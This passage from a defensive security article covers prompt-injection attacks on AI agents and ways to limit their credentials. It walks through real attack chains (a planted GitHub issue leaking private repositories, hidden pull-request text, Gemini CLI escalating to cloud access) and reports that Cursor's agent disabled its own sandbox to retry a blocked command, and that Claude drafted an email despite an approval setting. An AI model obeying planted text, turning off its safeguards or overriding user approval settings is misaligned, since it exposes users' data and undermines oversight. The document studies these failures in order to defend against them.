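| Open a pull request in `site` | Write `site` | Yes | Yes |

GitHub has no reason to refuse any of these requests, although together they publish private data. Let *G* be the permissions the token grants and *N* the permissions the task needs:

*G* = {read `site`, write `site`, read `payroll`}

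*N* = {read `site`, write `site`}

*G* \ *N* = {read `payroll`}

The last set contains the permissions that are no use for this task but are available to anyone who can mislead the agent.

Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server. A user asked an agent to look at the issues in a public repository, and an issue planted there led it to copy information from private repositories into a public pull request. The server worked as designed. Newer models would probably resist that issue more often, but a model that was fooled could still carry out the attack if its token had the same permissions.

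GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that a developer can limit to selected repositories and to read or write access. If the token in the example covered only `site`, GitHub would refuse the second request no matter what text had led the model to make it. GitHub's MCP server also has an optional lockdown mode, which keeps the agent from seeing text in public repositories written by people who don't have permission to change the code. This mode suits an agent that only writes code, but not one that sorts strangers' bug reports, because it would hide most of what that agent needs to read.

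Limiting the token is harder when a task needs both repositories, for example because a private application depends on a public library. The developer could let the agent read both but write to neither, and then publish the fix themselves. This prevents the agent from leaking private data through the pull request, though its network access would also need limits.

### A reviewer's access in Azure DevOps

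The same problem appeared in July 2026 in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for storing code, running builds and tracking work. *Microsoft Built the Guardrail. It Just Forgot One Door* (2026) describes the attack, which Manifold Security published on July 21. An attacker hid text in the description of a pull request so that it wasn't visible in a browser. When a developer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent read and followed the hidden text.

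The agent used the reviewer's credential, because the server's tools act with the access of whoever runs the agent. Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the attacker could use the reviewer's permissions to reach sensitive information, including in other projects. The attacker only needed to be able to write a pull request description that a colleague with more access would ask an agent to read.

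Microsoft's server had a safeguard that marked outside text as untrusted, but it didn't apply to pull request descriptions. Marking them would help, but models don't reliably respect such labels. The server also lacked a more important check, which was to refuse requests outside the project under review. Reviewing one pull request rarely requires access to everything the reviewer can open, and this check would have contained the attack even if the agent had followed the attacker's text.

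Microsoft released a hosted version of the server on August 5, according to its *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026). InfoQ (2026) notes that a hosted server means teams don't have to run their own or manage its credentials. But switching to the hosted version doesn't reduce what the reviewer's account can do.

### From a GitHub issue to a cloud project

Google used Gemini CLI to sort new issues in the tool's own public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and an automated job passed its text to the agent with approval prompts turned off. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, May 2026) reported that a single public issue could lead to control of the whole repository. Google fixed that flaw, which had the maximum severity of 10. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, August 2026) described a second attack that started with an issue and reached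 Google's cloud.

The credential was a file that the job used to sign in to Google Cloud. The sign-in method, Workload Identity Federation, avoids permanent keys. GitHub confirms the job's identity, and Google exchanges that confirmation for a short-lived token. Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* recommends this method over API keys, which developers have to replace by hand and can accidentally expose in logs. But the file was stored in plain text on the machine running the job, and anyone who obtained it while the job was running could also request tokens.

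The job's settings were supposed to limit the agent to reading files and printing text. Lisichkin first tried to make the agent read the credential file and print it in pieces, but the model lost track after about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long. Then, during testing, the agent ran a program that the settings should have forbidden. A newer version of Gemini CLI had renamed the setting that listed permitted tools, and Google's fix for the earlier flaw enforced the list only under the new name. The job still used the old name, so Gemini CLI ignored the list and, with approvals off, allowed every tool.

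The second missing check was in the cloud account. Google's set-up script let the job's account impersonate any other service account in the same cloud project, including one that could edit almost everything in it. An outsider could therefore have used an issue to mislead the agent, obtained the credential file, used it to act as the job's account, and then impersonated the more powerful account.

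Lisichkin ran the attack on a copy of the job, with the system prompt relaxed so that the agent would reliably attempt the command. The test shows what the settings allowed, but not how often the original agent would have complied. Google staff confirmed that the real account had the broad permission, but said its project was a sandbox used only for sorting issues. Outside companies may have faced a greater risk, because Google distributed the same script to them as the recommended way to set up Gemini CLI jobs.

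Lisichkin reported the problem on June 11. Google made its first fixes by June 17 and confirmed the repair on August 14. Google tightened the limits on tools, hid the credential file from the agent, and changed the script so that the job's account no longer has authority over the whole project. Changing the script doesn't remove permissions it granted earlier, so companies that used the old version should check their accounts. Gemini CLI also ignored a security setting it didn't recognize, so a renamed option let the agent run anything. It should have stopped with an error instead.

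### Logged-in browser sessions

A browser session usually can't be limited to part of an account, as a token can. After a user logs in, the website stores a cookie in the browser, and each later request that carries the cookie has the user's normal access. An agent that controls the browser gets access to every open session. aicentral reports that OpenAI released a Chrome extension in May 2026 that gives Codex access to the live browser, and that Anthropic's extension, which can act inside services where the user is logged in, has more than seven million downloads.

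A team at the University of Washington explains that browsers' same-origin policy, introduced in 1995, lets someone open an unsafe site in one tab and a bank account in another without the first site reading the second. An agent can undo this separation because it reads text from both tabs into one context and can act in either. Text on the unsafe site could lead the agent to copy information from the bank's tab to that site without breaking the policy.

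Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares such attacks to cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Many defenses against forgery check which site a request came from. They don't help when the agent opens the targeted site and clicks a button there, because the request then comes from that site. The researchers leaked data between sites in several agentic browsers, and blame inadequate isolation.

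In the abstract of a conference talk, Michael Bargury describes taking over accounts on Slack, X, the password manager 1Password and Claude by planting text in social media posts and calendar invitations. The attacks also copied data from Gmail and Google Drive and used a WhatsApp account for phishing. Even a calendar invitation, which most people would consider harmless, can carry a stranger's text to a browser agent that has access to the user's logged-in accounts.

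### EMBRACE: browsers inside coding tools

Several coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a website it is building or read documentation. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security published flaws in five of these tools under the name EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) explains that an ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can control what the address bar shows. Each vendor had relaxed its browser's restrictions to make it more useful to the agent, and in each product one of these rules failed.

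The table combines Zorz's account with the vendors' responses as of October 30, collected by Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*.

| Tool | What an attacker could reach | Missing check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Any file the user could read | No folder limit on local pages | Unfixed; OpenAI was working on it |
| VS Code | The same | The folder limit didn't cover background scripts | Unfixed; Microsoft declined the report |
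| Claude Desktop | The same | The same as VS Code | Anthropic accepted a matching report; no fix announced |
| Cursor | Any program the user could run | Any web page could pass text to the agent | Fixed October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Passwords typed into a fake login page | A page could report a false address | Fixed October 13 in version 1.1.29 |

In the first three tools, the attacker wrote the project that the developer asked the agent to set up. The agent offered a link to a page in the project, and one click opened the page in the built-in browser. On the researchers' machine, the page collected login keys for other computers, tokens for publishing packages and files of application secrets, and sent them out. The agent's permission rules had no effect because the browser read the files without a tool call from the agent.

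In Cursor, a web page used a button labeled "Start setup" to pass a hidden command to the agent, and the developer approved the command with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked it, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. Forever Security says the result depends on the model. But if an agent can turn off its own sandbox to finish a task, the user's approval is the last protection.

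Microsoft declined the report about VS Code because the user has to trust a project before opening it fully. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that everyone accepts the trust prompt because the tool is unusable otherwise. Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in this argument. Another reason to doubt Microsoft's answer is that VS Code already tried to confine a local page to the project folder, even in a trusted project, and the background script bypassed that limit.

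Until these tools are fixed, developers can open unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts the pages much more. Cornelißen also recommends logging in to accounts in an ordinary browser.

### When outsiders can call the agent

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to mislead an agent that is working for someone else. Some harnesses also accept requests over a network, and if they don't check who sent a request, an outsider can give the agent instructions directly.

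OpenClaw's gateway is a continuously running program that receives messages from the user's chat accounts and offers a control page. It normally accepts connections only from the same machine, but some users made it reachable from the internet so they could use it away from home. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed how this could let visitors bypass the login check. The gateway trusted local connections, and when users put a common type of relay in front of it, every visitor appeared to be local. A visitor could then read the owner's conversations and stored keys, and give the agent orders.

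Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 reachable OpenClaw gateways on January 31, 2026. The count doesn't show how many would have accepted commands from a stranger, because a reachable gateway can still require a token. The count also dates from the product's first weeks of popularity, so it may not match the current number.

Keeping the gateway off the internet doesn't fully protect it, because the owner's browser can still reach it. In versions before 2026.1.29, a link could make OpenClaw's control page connect to an attacker's server and send it the gateway's token without the owner's confirmation. This flaw, CVE-2026-25253, gave the attacker a valid credential for the agent itself.

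Programs that offer tools to agents can make the same mistake. Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, which is separate from its Azure DevOps MCP server, did not require a login for a critical function, according to STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* (2026), so an attacker without an account could obtain information over the network. Microsoft has released a fix.

An agent's gateway needs the same protection as the most powerful account connected to it. Every connection should require authentication, including local ones, because a local address doesn't prove that the owner sent the request.

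### Four ways to limit a credential

Developers can reduce what a misled agent does with a credential in four main ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Use of a stolen token long afterward | Misuse while the token is valid |
| Token scoped to one task | Access to unrelated data and actions | Harm within the task's own permissions |
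| Separate agent identity | Automatic access to everything the user can reach | Misuse of whatever the agent's account can reach |
| Proxy that holds the secret | Copying the secret out of the agent's environment | Harmful requests that the proxy accepts |

Short token lifetimes help least against prompt injection, because the agent can use the token immediately. In the Gemini CLI case, the tokens were short-lived, but an attacker could have prolonged access by keeping the job running. The attack endangered the whole project because the account's permissions were too broad, so a narrower role would have helped more than a shorter lifetime.

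Task scoping has the clearest benefit in the cases above, where it would have protected the private repository, the reviewer's other projects and the more powerful cloud account. But the scope is hard to decide before the agent starts, because someone investigating a bug may not know which repositories matter. People who have to approve many small extensions are likely to grant one large one. Services also have to offer suitable limits, which websites rarely do for browser sessions.

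An agent with a separate identity has its own account instead of using the user's. Administrators can then give it less access, find its actions in the logs and disable it without locking the user out. This works well for a browser agent, which could have its own mailbox and calendar but no access to the user's bank. A separate account helps little if an administrator copies all the user's permissions to it to avoid interruptions.

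A proxy keeps the secret outside the sandbox and adds it to a request only after checking where the request is going. Anthropic uses this method for Git in the cloud version of Claude Code. The agent has a limited credential that works only with the proxy, and the proxy checks details such as the destination branch before attaching the real token. A page in an EMBRACE attack can't read the real token because it isn't on the disk. But a proxy that only checks for GitHub's address would have let all three requests in the `payroll` example through, because they all went to GitHub. To block them, it would also have to check the repository.

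These measures work best together. A GitHub App, for instance, gives an automated program its own identity and issues tokens that last one hour and can be limited to particular repositories, and a proxy can hold those tokens. Combining the measures takes more set-up for each service, so a developer working alone may reasonably start by limiting credentials to what the task needs.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

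A token whose scope is right at the start of a job can be too broad later. Suppose an agent needs two minutes to read a production log and then spends the afternoon updating documentation from public web pages. If its access to the log lasts an hour, text planted on those pages could lead it to misuse that access during the remaining 58 minutes, when it no longer needs it. Rashidi calls a permission that remains valid after its subtask has closed "lingering authority".

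PORTICO, a research system that Rashidi summarizes, withdraws permissions as soon as the subtask they were issued for is complete. The permissions also expire after a set time, in case the subtask never ends cleanly.

The harness has to detect when a subtask is over so it can withdraw the agent's access. If it relies on the agent to report this, planted text can cause the agent to keep the subtask open. The harness could instead use an event it can observe, such as the log tool returning its result, but an agent that needs to read the log again would then have to request access again. The harness also has to revoke any credentials the agent obtained with the original one. In the Gemini CLI case, the credential file could produce tokens for other accounts, and deleting the file wouldn't have canceled tokens already issued. Ending a permission also doesn't remove what the agent has read, since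 the log is still in its context.

### What an agent's identity can prove

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents. NIST proposes a project to demonstrate how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents. It also requests advice on how to identify an agent, limit its access when its actions are hard to predict, and link each action to the person who authorized it. The paper doesn't set requirements.

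An established standard for exchanging tokens already allows one token to name both the user and the program acting for them, so a service could apply stricter rules to the agent than to the person. However, adoption is uneven. InfoQ observes that the Model Context Protocol can standardize how a harness finds and calls tools without ensuring that a company's identity system will let that harness log in. Some teams therefore couldn't use Microsoft's hosted Azure DevOps server and had to keep managing credentials themselves, while colleagues using Copilot didn't have to.

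Even a perfect identity system would let GitHub verify only that a particular agent was acting for a particular developer. In the `payroll` example, that would be true of all three requests, including the one the stranger's issue caused. A service could use the agent's identity to refuse private data by default, but it would still need the harness to supply a limit set before the agent read the issue.

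## Designs that limit damage when the model is fooled

Several recent designs assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, they set limits on what it may do. The harness, or software outside it, sets these limits using only trusted input, stores them where the model can't change them, and checks every action against them. The designs differ in what they store, which can be a list of permitted actions, a complete plan, or a record of where each piece of information came from.

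### A separate set of permissions for each agent

In the test repair described at the start, a planted test fixture prints a false notice telling the agent to replace a signing key. A policy for the whole task can't prevent this edit, because the repair needs permission to change source code. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, an extension to the open-source coding agent Pi, to handle this case. It divides the repair among several agents and gives each one only the permissions its part needs.

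CapScope represents a capability as a pair, Cap[*e*, *φ*]. Here *e* is a type of effect (reading a file, writing a file or running a command) and *φ* is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a path lies below a certain folder. A capability covers a call if the effect type matches and the arguments pass the test. The harness follows links in a path before testing it. It splits compound commands and tests each part, and it rejects nested commands.

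The system creates capabilities in a step called minting. Before the agent opens any file, the harness sends a language model the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code then checks the prediction, turns it into capabilities and fixes them as the upper limit on what the agent is allowed to do during the session. File names can still contain planted text, and the evaluation did not test this.

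The harness narrows these permissions when the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, delegates a subtask. The orchestrator proposes capabilities for the subagent, and the harness keeps a proposed Cap[*e*, *φ*′] only if the ceiling contains some Cap[*e*, *φ*] for which:

*φ*′(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*), for all arguments *a*

The new capability can only permit actions that are already permitted. For example, permission to write anywhere in `src/` can be narrowed to permission to write one file there, but not the other way around.

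Finally, the harness checks every tool call against the capabilities of the agent that made it. The table shows how this works for the runner, the subagent that runs the tests.

| | Read | Write | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the task | The whole project | `src/` | `pytest` and `mypy src/` |
| Runner | `tests/` | Nothing | `pytest` |

The runner reads a test file, runs the tests and receives the false notice. If it then tries to replace the key, the harness blocks the edit because the runner has no write access. The patcher, a different subagent, can still fix the bug. However, the runner may report the requested edit to the orchestrator, which could accept it as genuine and pass it on to the patcher.

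Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in a README, AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to do something plausible but unnecessary, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Every set-up divided the work among four agents in the same way and used the same model, qwen3.5-flash. They ran each combination three times, for 300 runs in total.

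| Authorization | Injected effect executed | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy blocked only familiar dangers, such as reading secrets, so it did almost nothing against ordinary-looking actions. A policy written for the task helped, but every agent still had all the permissions that any agent needed. Under CapScope, the model proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness rather than the model's judgment.

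All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A capability can be broader than the subtask needs, or planted text can influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, which affects the capabilities the subagent gets. In both cases, the action must be within the ceiling.

In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the runner found the right fix, but the orchestrator never passed it to an agent that could write. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. Runs were slow partly because nobody was there to stop the model when it repeatedly attempted a blocked action. In 27 of the 34 runs where it proposed the attack, it tried more than once.

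These results are encouraging, but they come from tests of one model on small repairs whose needs are easy to predict. CapScope also doesn't keep data confidential. Search commands can read files outside the agent's permitted folders, and the agent can copy data it is allowed to read into a file it is allowed to write.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, sets the agent's whole plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls tools. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and passes values between steps, so the planner never reads them.

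Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The planner's program has three steps:

1. Fetch the channel's messages.
2. Have the second model extract Bob's address.
3. Send the meeting time to that address.

The control flow is the choice and order of these steps, and the data flow is how values move between them. A planted message can't add a fourth step, such as forwarding the channel's history, because the program is already written, but it can still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, so a policy can block sending anything to an address taken from untrusted text. (CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they describe data, not permissions.) In this example, that policy would also block the legitimate task, since the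 address has to come from the channel.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. In the test, an orchestrator got information about job applicants from a database agent, had it summarized, and put the summary, which included planted text, in its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. A study by He and colleagues found that ordinary harnesses also lose track of where text came from when they brief subagents.

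The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions to the receiving planner, and the other carries values from tools as variables that the planner can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, with 949 attacks per model and set-up.

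| Model | Attacks succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The attacks rarely succeeded against those models even without CaMeL, so in these tests its main effect on them was to make them less useful. CaMeL's benefit to a strong model would come from stopping attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result doesn't mean it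 is immune. They also ran the tests without any data policies, so the figures measure only the protection of control flow.

Planning in advance is hardest when the agent works through a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that wrote complete programs for such tasks without seeing the screen. The planner had to prepare for login pages, pop-ups and failed clicks, so its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. About half of each program was backup steps that never ran. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working normally.

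Attackers could still choose which of the program's branches ran. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program included a routine step to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The attack worked without adding a step to the program, and a policy on clicking would not have helped much because the effect of a click depends on what is clicked.

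CaMeLoT, a later extension, checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a company may require a security team's approval before its agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks this rule. If it finds one, it sends the path back to the planner, which tries to write a better program. This catches a missing approval before the agent spends an hour on the earlier steps. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT can also reject a safe program.

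CaMeL's labels can also miss a leak. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, an unchanged variable still reveals something about the secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of these designs, shows that CaMeL doesn't label the variable when the program skips the branch that would change it.

### Following information through permitted actions

Information-flow control applies labels more generally, without requiring a fixed plan. In a variation on the earlier example, the task needs both the public `site` repository, which contains the stranger's issue, and the private `payroll` repository. The agent therefore needs to read `payroll` and open a public pull request. A capability check would allow each call, even if a planted instruction told the agent to copy payroll data into the pull request.

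A flow check also considers what the agent has already read. Fides, another 2025 design, keeps a label for the agent's context that combines the labels of everything in it, according to *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests. One part of the label records who may read the data, and the other whether all of it came from trusted sources. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then text derived from both repositories has:

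*R*(`site` + `payroll`) = *R*(`site`) ∩ *R*(`payroll`) = everyone ∩ company staff = company staff

The stranger's issue also makes the combined text untrusted. A public pull request would show that text to people outside *R*, so the harness blocks the pull request or asks the user.

A shell makes this harder, because the text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will read. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, therefore built a shell that watches commands as they run. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that a command or its subprocesses open, and a proxy records every server they contact. Flowsh then calculates the command's label ℓ, where ⊔ combines labels and keeps the stricter restriction:

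ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted)

Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the label allows it. It checks network requests before sending them, since nobody can take back data that a server has received. It also stores labels with the files, so text planted in a file stays untrusted in later sessions.

In one example, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential design document with published research. A downloaded paper contains planted instructions to install a comparison tool that would send the document to an attacker. Flowsh lets the agent download and read the paper, and stops it only when it tries to install and run the tool.

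Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times, and on 19 attacks based on those tasks. As a worst case, they assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output once the model had read the planted text. The comparison sandboxes followed fixed rules, and the standard one resembled Claude Code's.

| Set-up | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
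|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

With approvals, Flowsh came close to the unrestricted set-up's completion rate, with far fewer prompts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming and system tasks, it completed 67.8% of runs instead of 77.5% and needed 0.4 approvals per completed task instead of 9.7. Some of the lost runs needed a server or other program to keep running in the background, but Flowsh ends every process when its command finishes.

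The comparison favors Flowsh in two ways. The other setups asked about every call they couldn't guarantee to be safe, whereas real users save rules to avoid most of those prompts. The approver was also simulated and never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether Flowsh's explanations help real users make better decisions.

Without approvals, Flowsh completed only six of the 27 office-task runs that combined private data with untrusted text, but all 24 of the others. Many useful office tasks combine the two, such as answering a stranger's email using the company's files.

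Labels are also imprecise. Flowsh gives each file a single label and each website a single label, so every page on GitHub has the same label, whoever wrote it. It also treats every file a command opens as influencing everything the command produces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every restriction, and suggests less strict labels for material whose origin can be verified, such as signed documentation. Monitoring also slows the agent down. Each Flowsh command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the unrestricted sandbox, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

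### Layered checks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, combine many weaker checks. Their harness, SafeHarness, works in four layers:

1. It filters text before the model reads it and records the text's source.
2. It checks each proposed call with rules and sends doubtful ones to a second model, which judges whether planted text caused the call.
3. It limits each tool by risk level, number of uses and time, and detects changes to tool descriptions.
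4. It saves the agent's state at intervals, so that it can return to an earlier state after an attack.

When one layer detects an attack, the others become stricter. For example, the agent loses its most dangerous tools and regains them gradually if it behaves safely.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with two modes of the DeepSeek-V3.2 model and three ways of organizing the agent. With the simplest organization and the standard mode, attack success fell from 49.2% to 26.4%. Across all six combinations, it fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. Task completion hardly changed for single agents, but dropped from 86.5% to 77.9% when a second agent reviewed each action.

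An attack that works a quarter of the time is still a serious problem. Lin and colleagues argue that their layers are sufficient because each phase of the agent's work has one, but the layers help only if they are reliable. SafeHarness depends partly on models that read the same deceptive text as the agent. It also issues permission tokens for every available tool, whatever the task. The tools in the test were simulated, a model graded the results, and the attacks were not adapted to the defense. Surprisingly, with the simplest organization, a safety policy in the system prompt reduced attack success to 38.7%, a larger reduction than either of the two external filters achieved.

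### An outer boundary around the harness

CapScope and SafeHarness rely on the harness to enforce their limits. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues against this because developers increasingly build harnesses from replaceable plugins, and software designed to be modified can't reliably protect itself from modification. NVIDIA instead offers OpenShell, an open-source runtime that starts before the harness and runs it in a sandbox, along with its plugins, MCP servers and tools. Each subagent gets its own runtime with limits it can't exceed.

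Under NVIDIA's rule, "Above proposes; below decides", the harness can request access, but only the runtime can grant it. An agent running inside this boundary couldn't turn it off to finish a task, as Cursor's agent did with its own sandbox in the EMBRACE tests. Warning signs can reduce the agent's access but never increase it, so a classifier that judged an action harmless could not override a policy that forbids it. OpenShell also keeps credentials away from the agent. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the agent holds a placeholder, which the runtime replaces with the real credential only for approved destinations.

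This boundary would contain many of the harness flaws described earlier, including settings files that start programs before the user has agreed. It still has the weaknesses of any sandbox that shares files with programs outside it. Kim and colleagues classify OpenShell as a static sandbox because its policy lists the files and servers an agent can reach and doesn't depend on what the agent has read. If the policy allows access to both `payroll` and GitHub, the agent can send payroll data to GitHub. NVIDIA publishes no attack success rate for OpenShell and concedes that a policy can be wrong.

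### Meta's Rule of Two

A team can reduce the danger without any new software by limiting which powers it combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces the idea with an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, has access to the user's inbox and can send replies. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule is that an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

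- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

The `payroll` attack needs all three, so removing the agent's access to `payroll`, for instance with a token limited to `site`, prevents it. The rule is easy to remember and helps a team notice a dangerous combination before building anything.

A diagram that accompanies the rule labels every pair of properties "Safe", which goes too far. In the signing key attack, the agent reads a stranger's test output and changes a file, which creates a backdoor without requiring any private data. A team could count the source code as a sensitive system, but then nearly every coding task on an outside contribution would have all three properties and the rule would forbid it. Meta is more careful in its own wording, promising only to avoid the most severe consequences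 of prompt injection.

How much the rule limits what an agent can do depends on how strictly a team applies it. As a rough guide, Flowsh without approvals completed only 22% of the runs that combined untrusted text with private data, even though it blocked only particular flows. An agent that lost one of the powers altogether would probably complete even fewer such tasks.

### Comparing the designs

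| Design | What it trusts | Measured protection | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | The harness, its scope tests and the initial ceiling | 3 of 75 attacks succeeded, against 33 to 47 | 68 of 75 repairs, against 68 to 72; about twice the time |
| multi-CaMeL | The planner's input and the interpreter | 0.0% of attacks succeeded, against 12.9% | About 25 points fewer tasks on average, or 14 for the strongest models |
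| Flowsh without approvals | The kernel, monitor, proxy and labels | 0 of 40 attacks succeeded, against 51 of 51 | 58.8% of office tasks completed, against 94.1% |
| SafeHarness | The harness, its rules and the judging model | Attack success 17 to 25 points lower | Up to 9 points fewer tasks |
| OpenShell | The runtime, the kernel and the policy | No published figure | Any access the policy leaves out |
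| Rule of Two | Whatever enforces the limit | Depends on the enforcement | Tasks that need all three properties |

Readers can't use the percentages to rank the designs, because the tests used different models, tasks and attackers. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on agent execution and found that researchers almost never compare isolation with capability systems on the same benchmark.

The designs also protect against different failures. CapScope can stop the false key edit but not a leak through permitted actions, which Flowsh can stop. An outer runtime limits the damage if the harness itself fails. A team could use all three, and Bouras and colleagues recommend adding flow tracking and a process sandbox to CapScope. However, the team would then take on the drawbacks of all three and could make mistakes in each policy.

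### Research proposals and commercial agents

Few of these ideas have reached the permission settings that ordinary users see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. Of the proposed systems, 12 required little effort from the user, 11 had formally defined policies, and 12 enforced policies without relying on a model's judgment, but none fully achieved all three.

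When the researchers tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026, the agents tended either to ask the user often or to let a model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser and opened Gmail freely. In Claude's chat product, a tool set to "Needs approval" once created an email draft without asking. Claude explained that the user's request had implied permission. A draft is fairly harmless, but the user had chosen a setting that seemed to require approval first.

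Most of the commercial products offered users some way to change or revoke a permission later, while only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. However, the researchers found no way within Cowork, one of the commercial products, to revoke access to a folder during a session.

The gap has practical causes. Researchers can show that a policy works on a fixed set of tasks, but a company has to support users who never write policies and who blame the product when it refuses a request. A prompt or a classifier works without any set-up. CapScope's initial prediction is meant to provide the same convenience by having a model write the policy, but the two missing permissions are examples of the errors users would face with no one there to help.

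### When the task is unpredictable

An engineer investigating an outage may have to read one log to learn which to check next. A plan written in advance can't include a server that nobody expected to need, and a permission limit broad enough to cover every server gives an attacker more access if the model is fooled.

Sometimes an agent's next step has to come from untrusted text. A developer who asks an agent to fix a reported bug usually wants it to follow the reporter's steps for reproducing the bug. The limits in two of the designs above prevent this. CaMeL's planner can't read the report, and in some of Flowsh's failed runs, the task required opening a link from an untrusted GitHub issue, but the agent did not open it.

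Labels can be more flexible than complete separation. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent can keep using tools after reading untrusted text, but only for actions that its new label permits. For example, the subagent could run the reporter's steps in a disposable project without being able to publish anything. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs that look for another way to finish a task when the labels block the first one.

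The harness can also ask the user for one more permission. In CapScope, an approval mints a new permission separately from the conversation, so the model can't approve its own request. But planted text may have prompted the request, and frequent requests can cause approval fatigue here too, so these designs need requests to be rare. They were rare in Flowsh's tests, but an unpredictable investigation could produce one at every step.

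### When the policy is wrong

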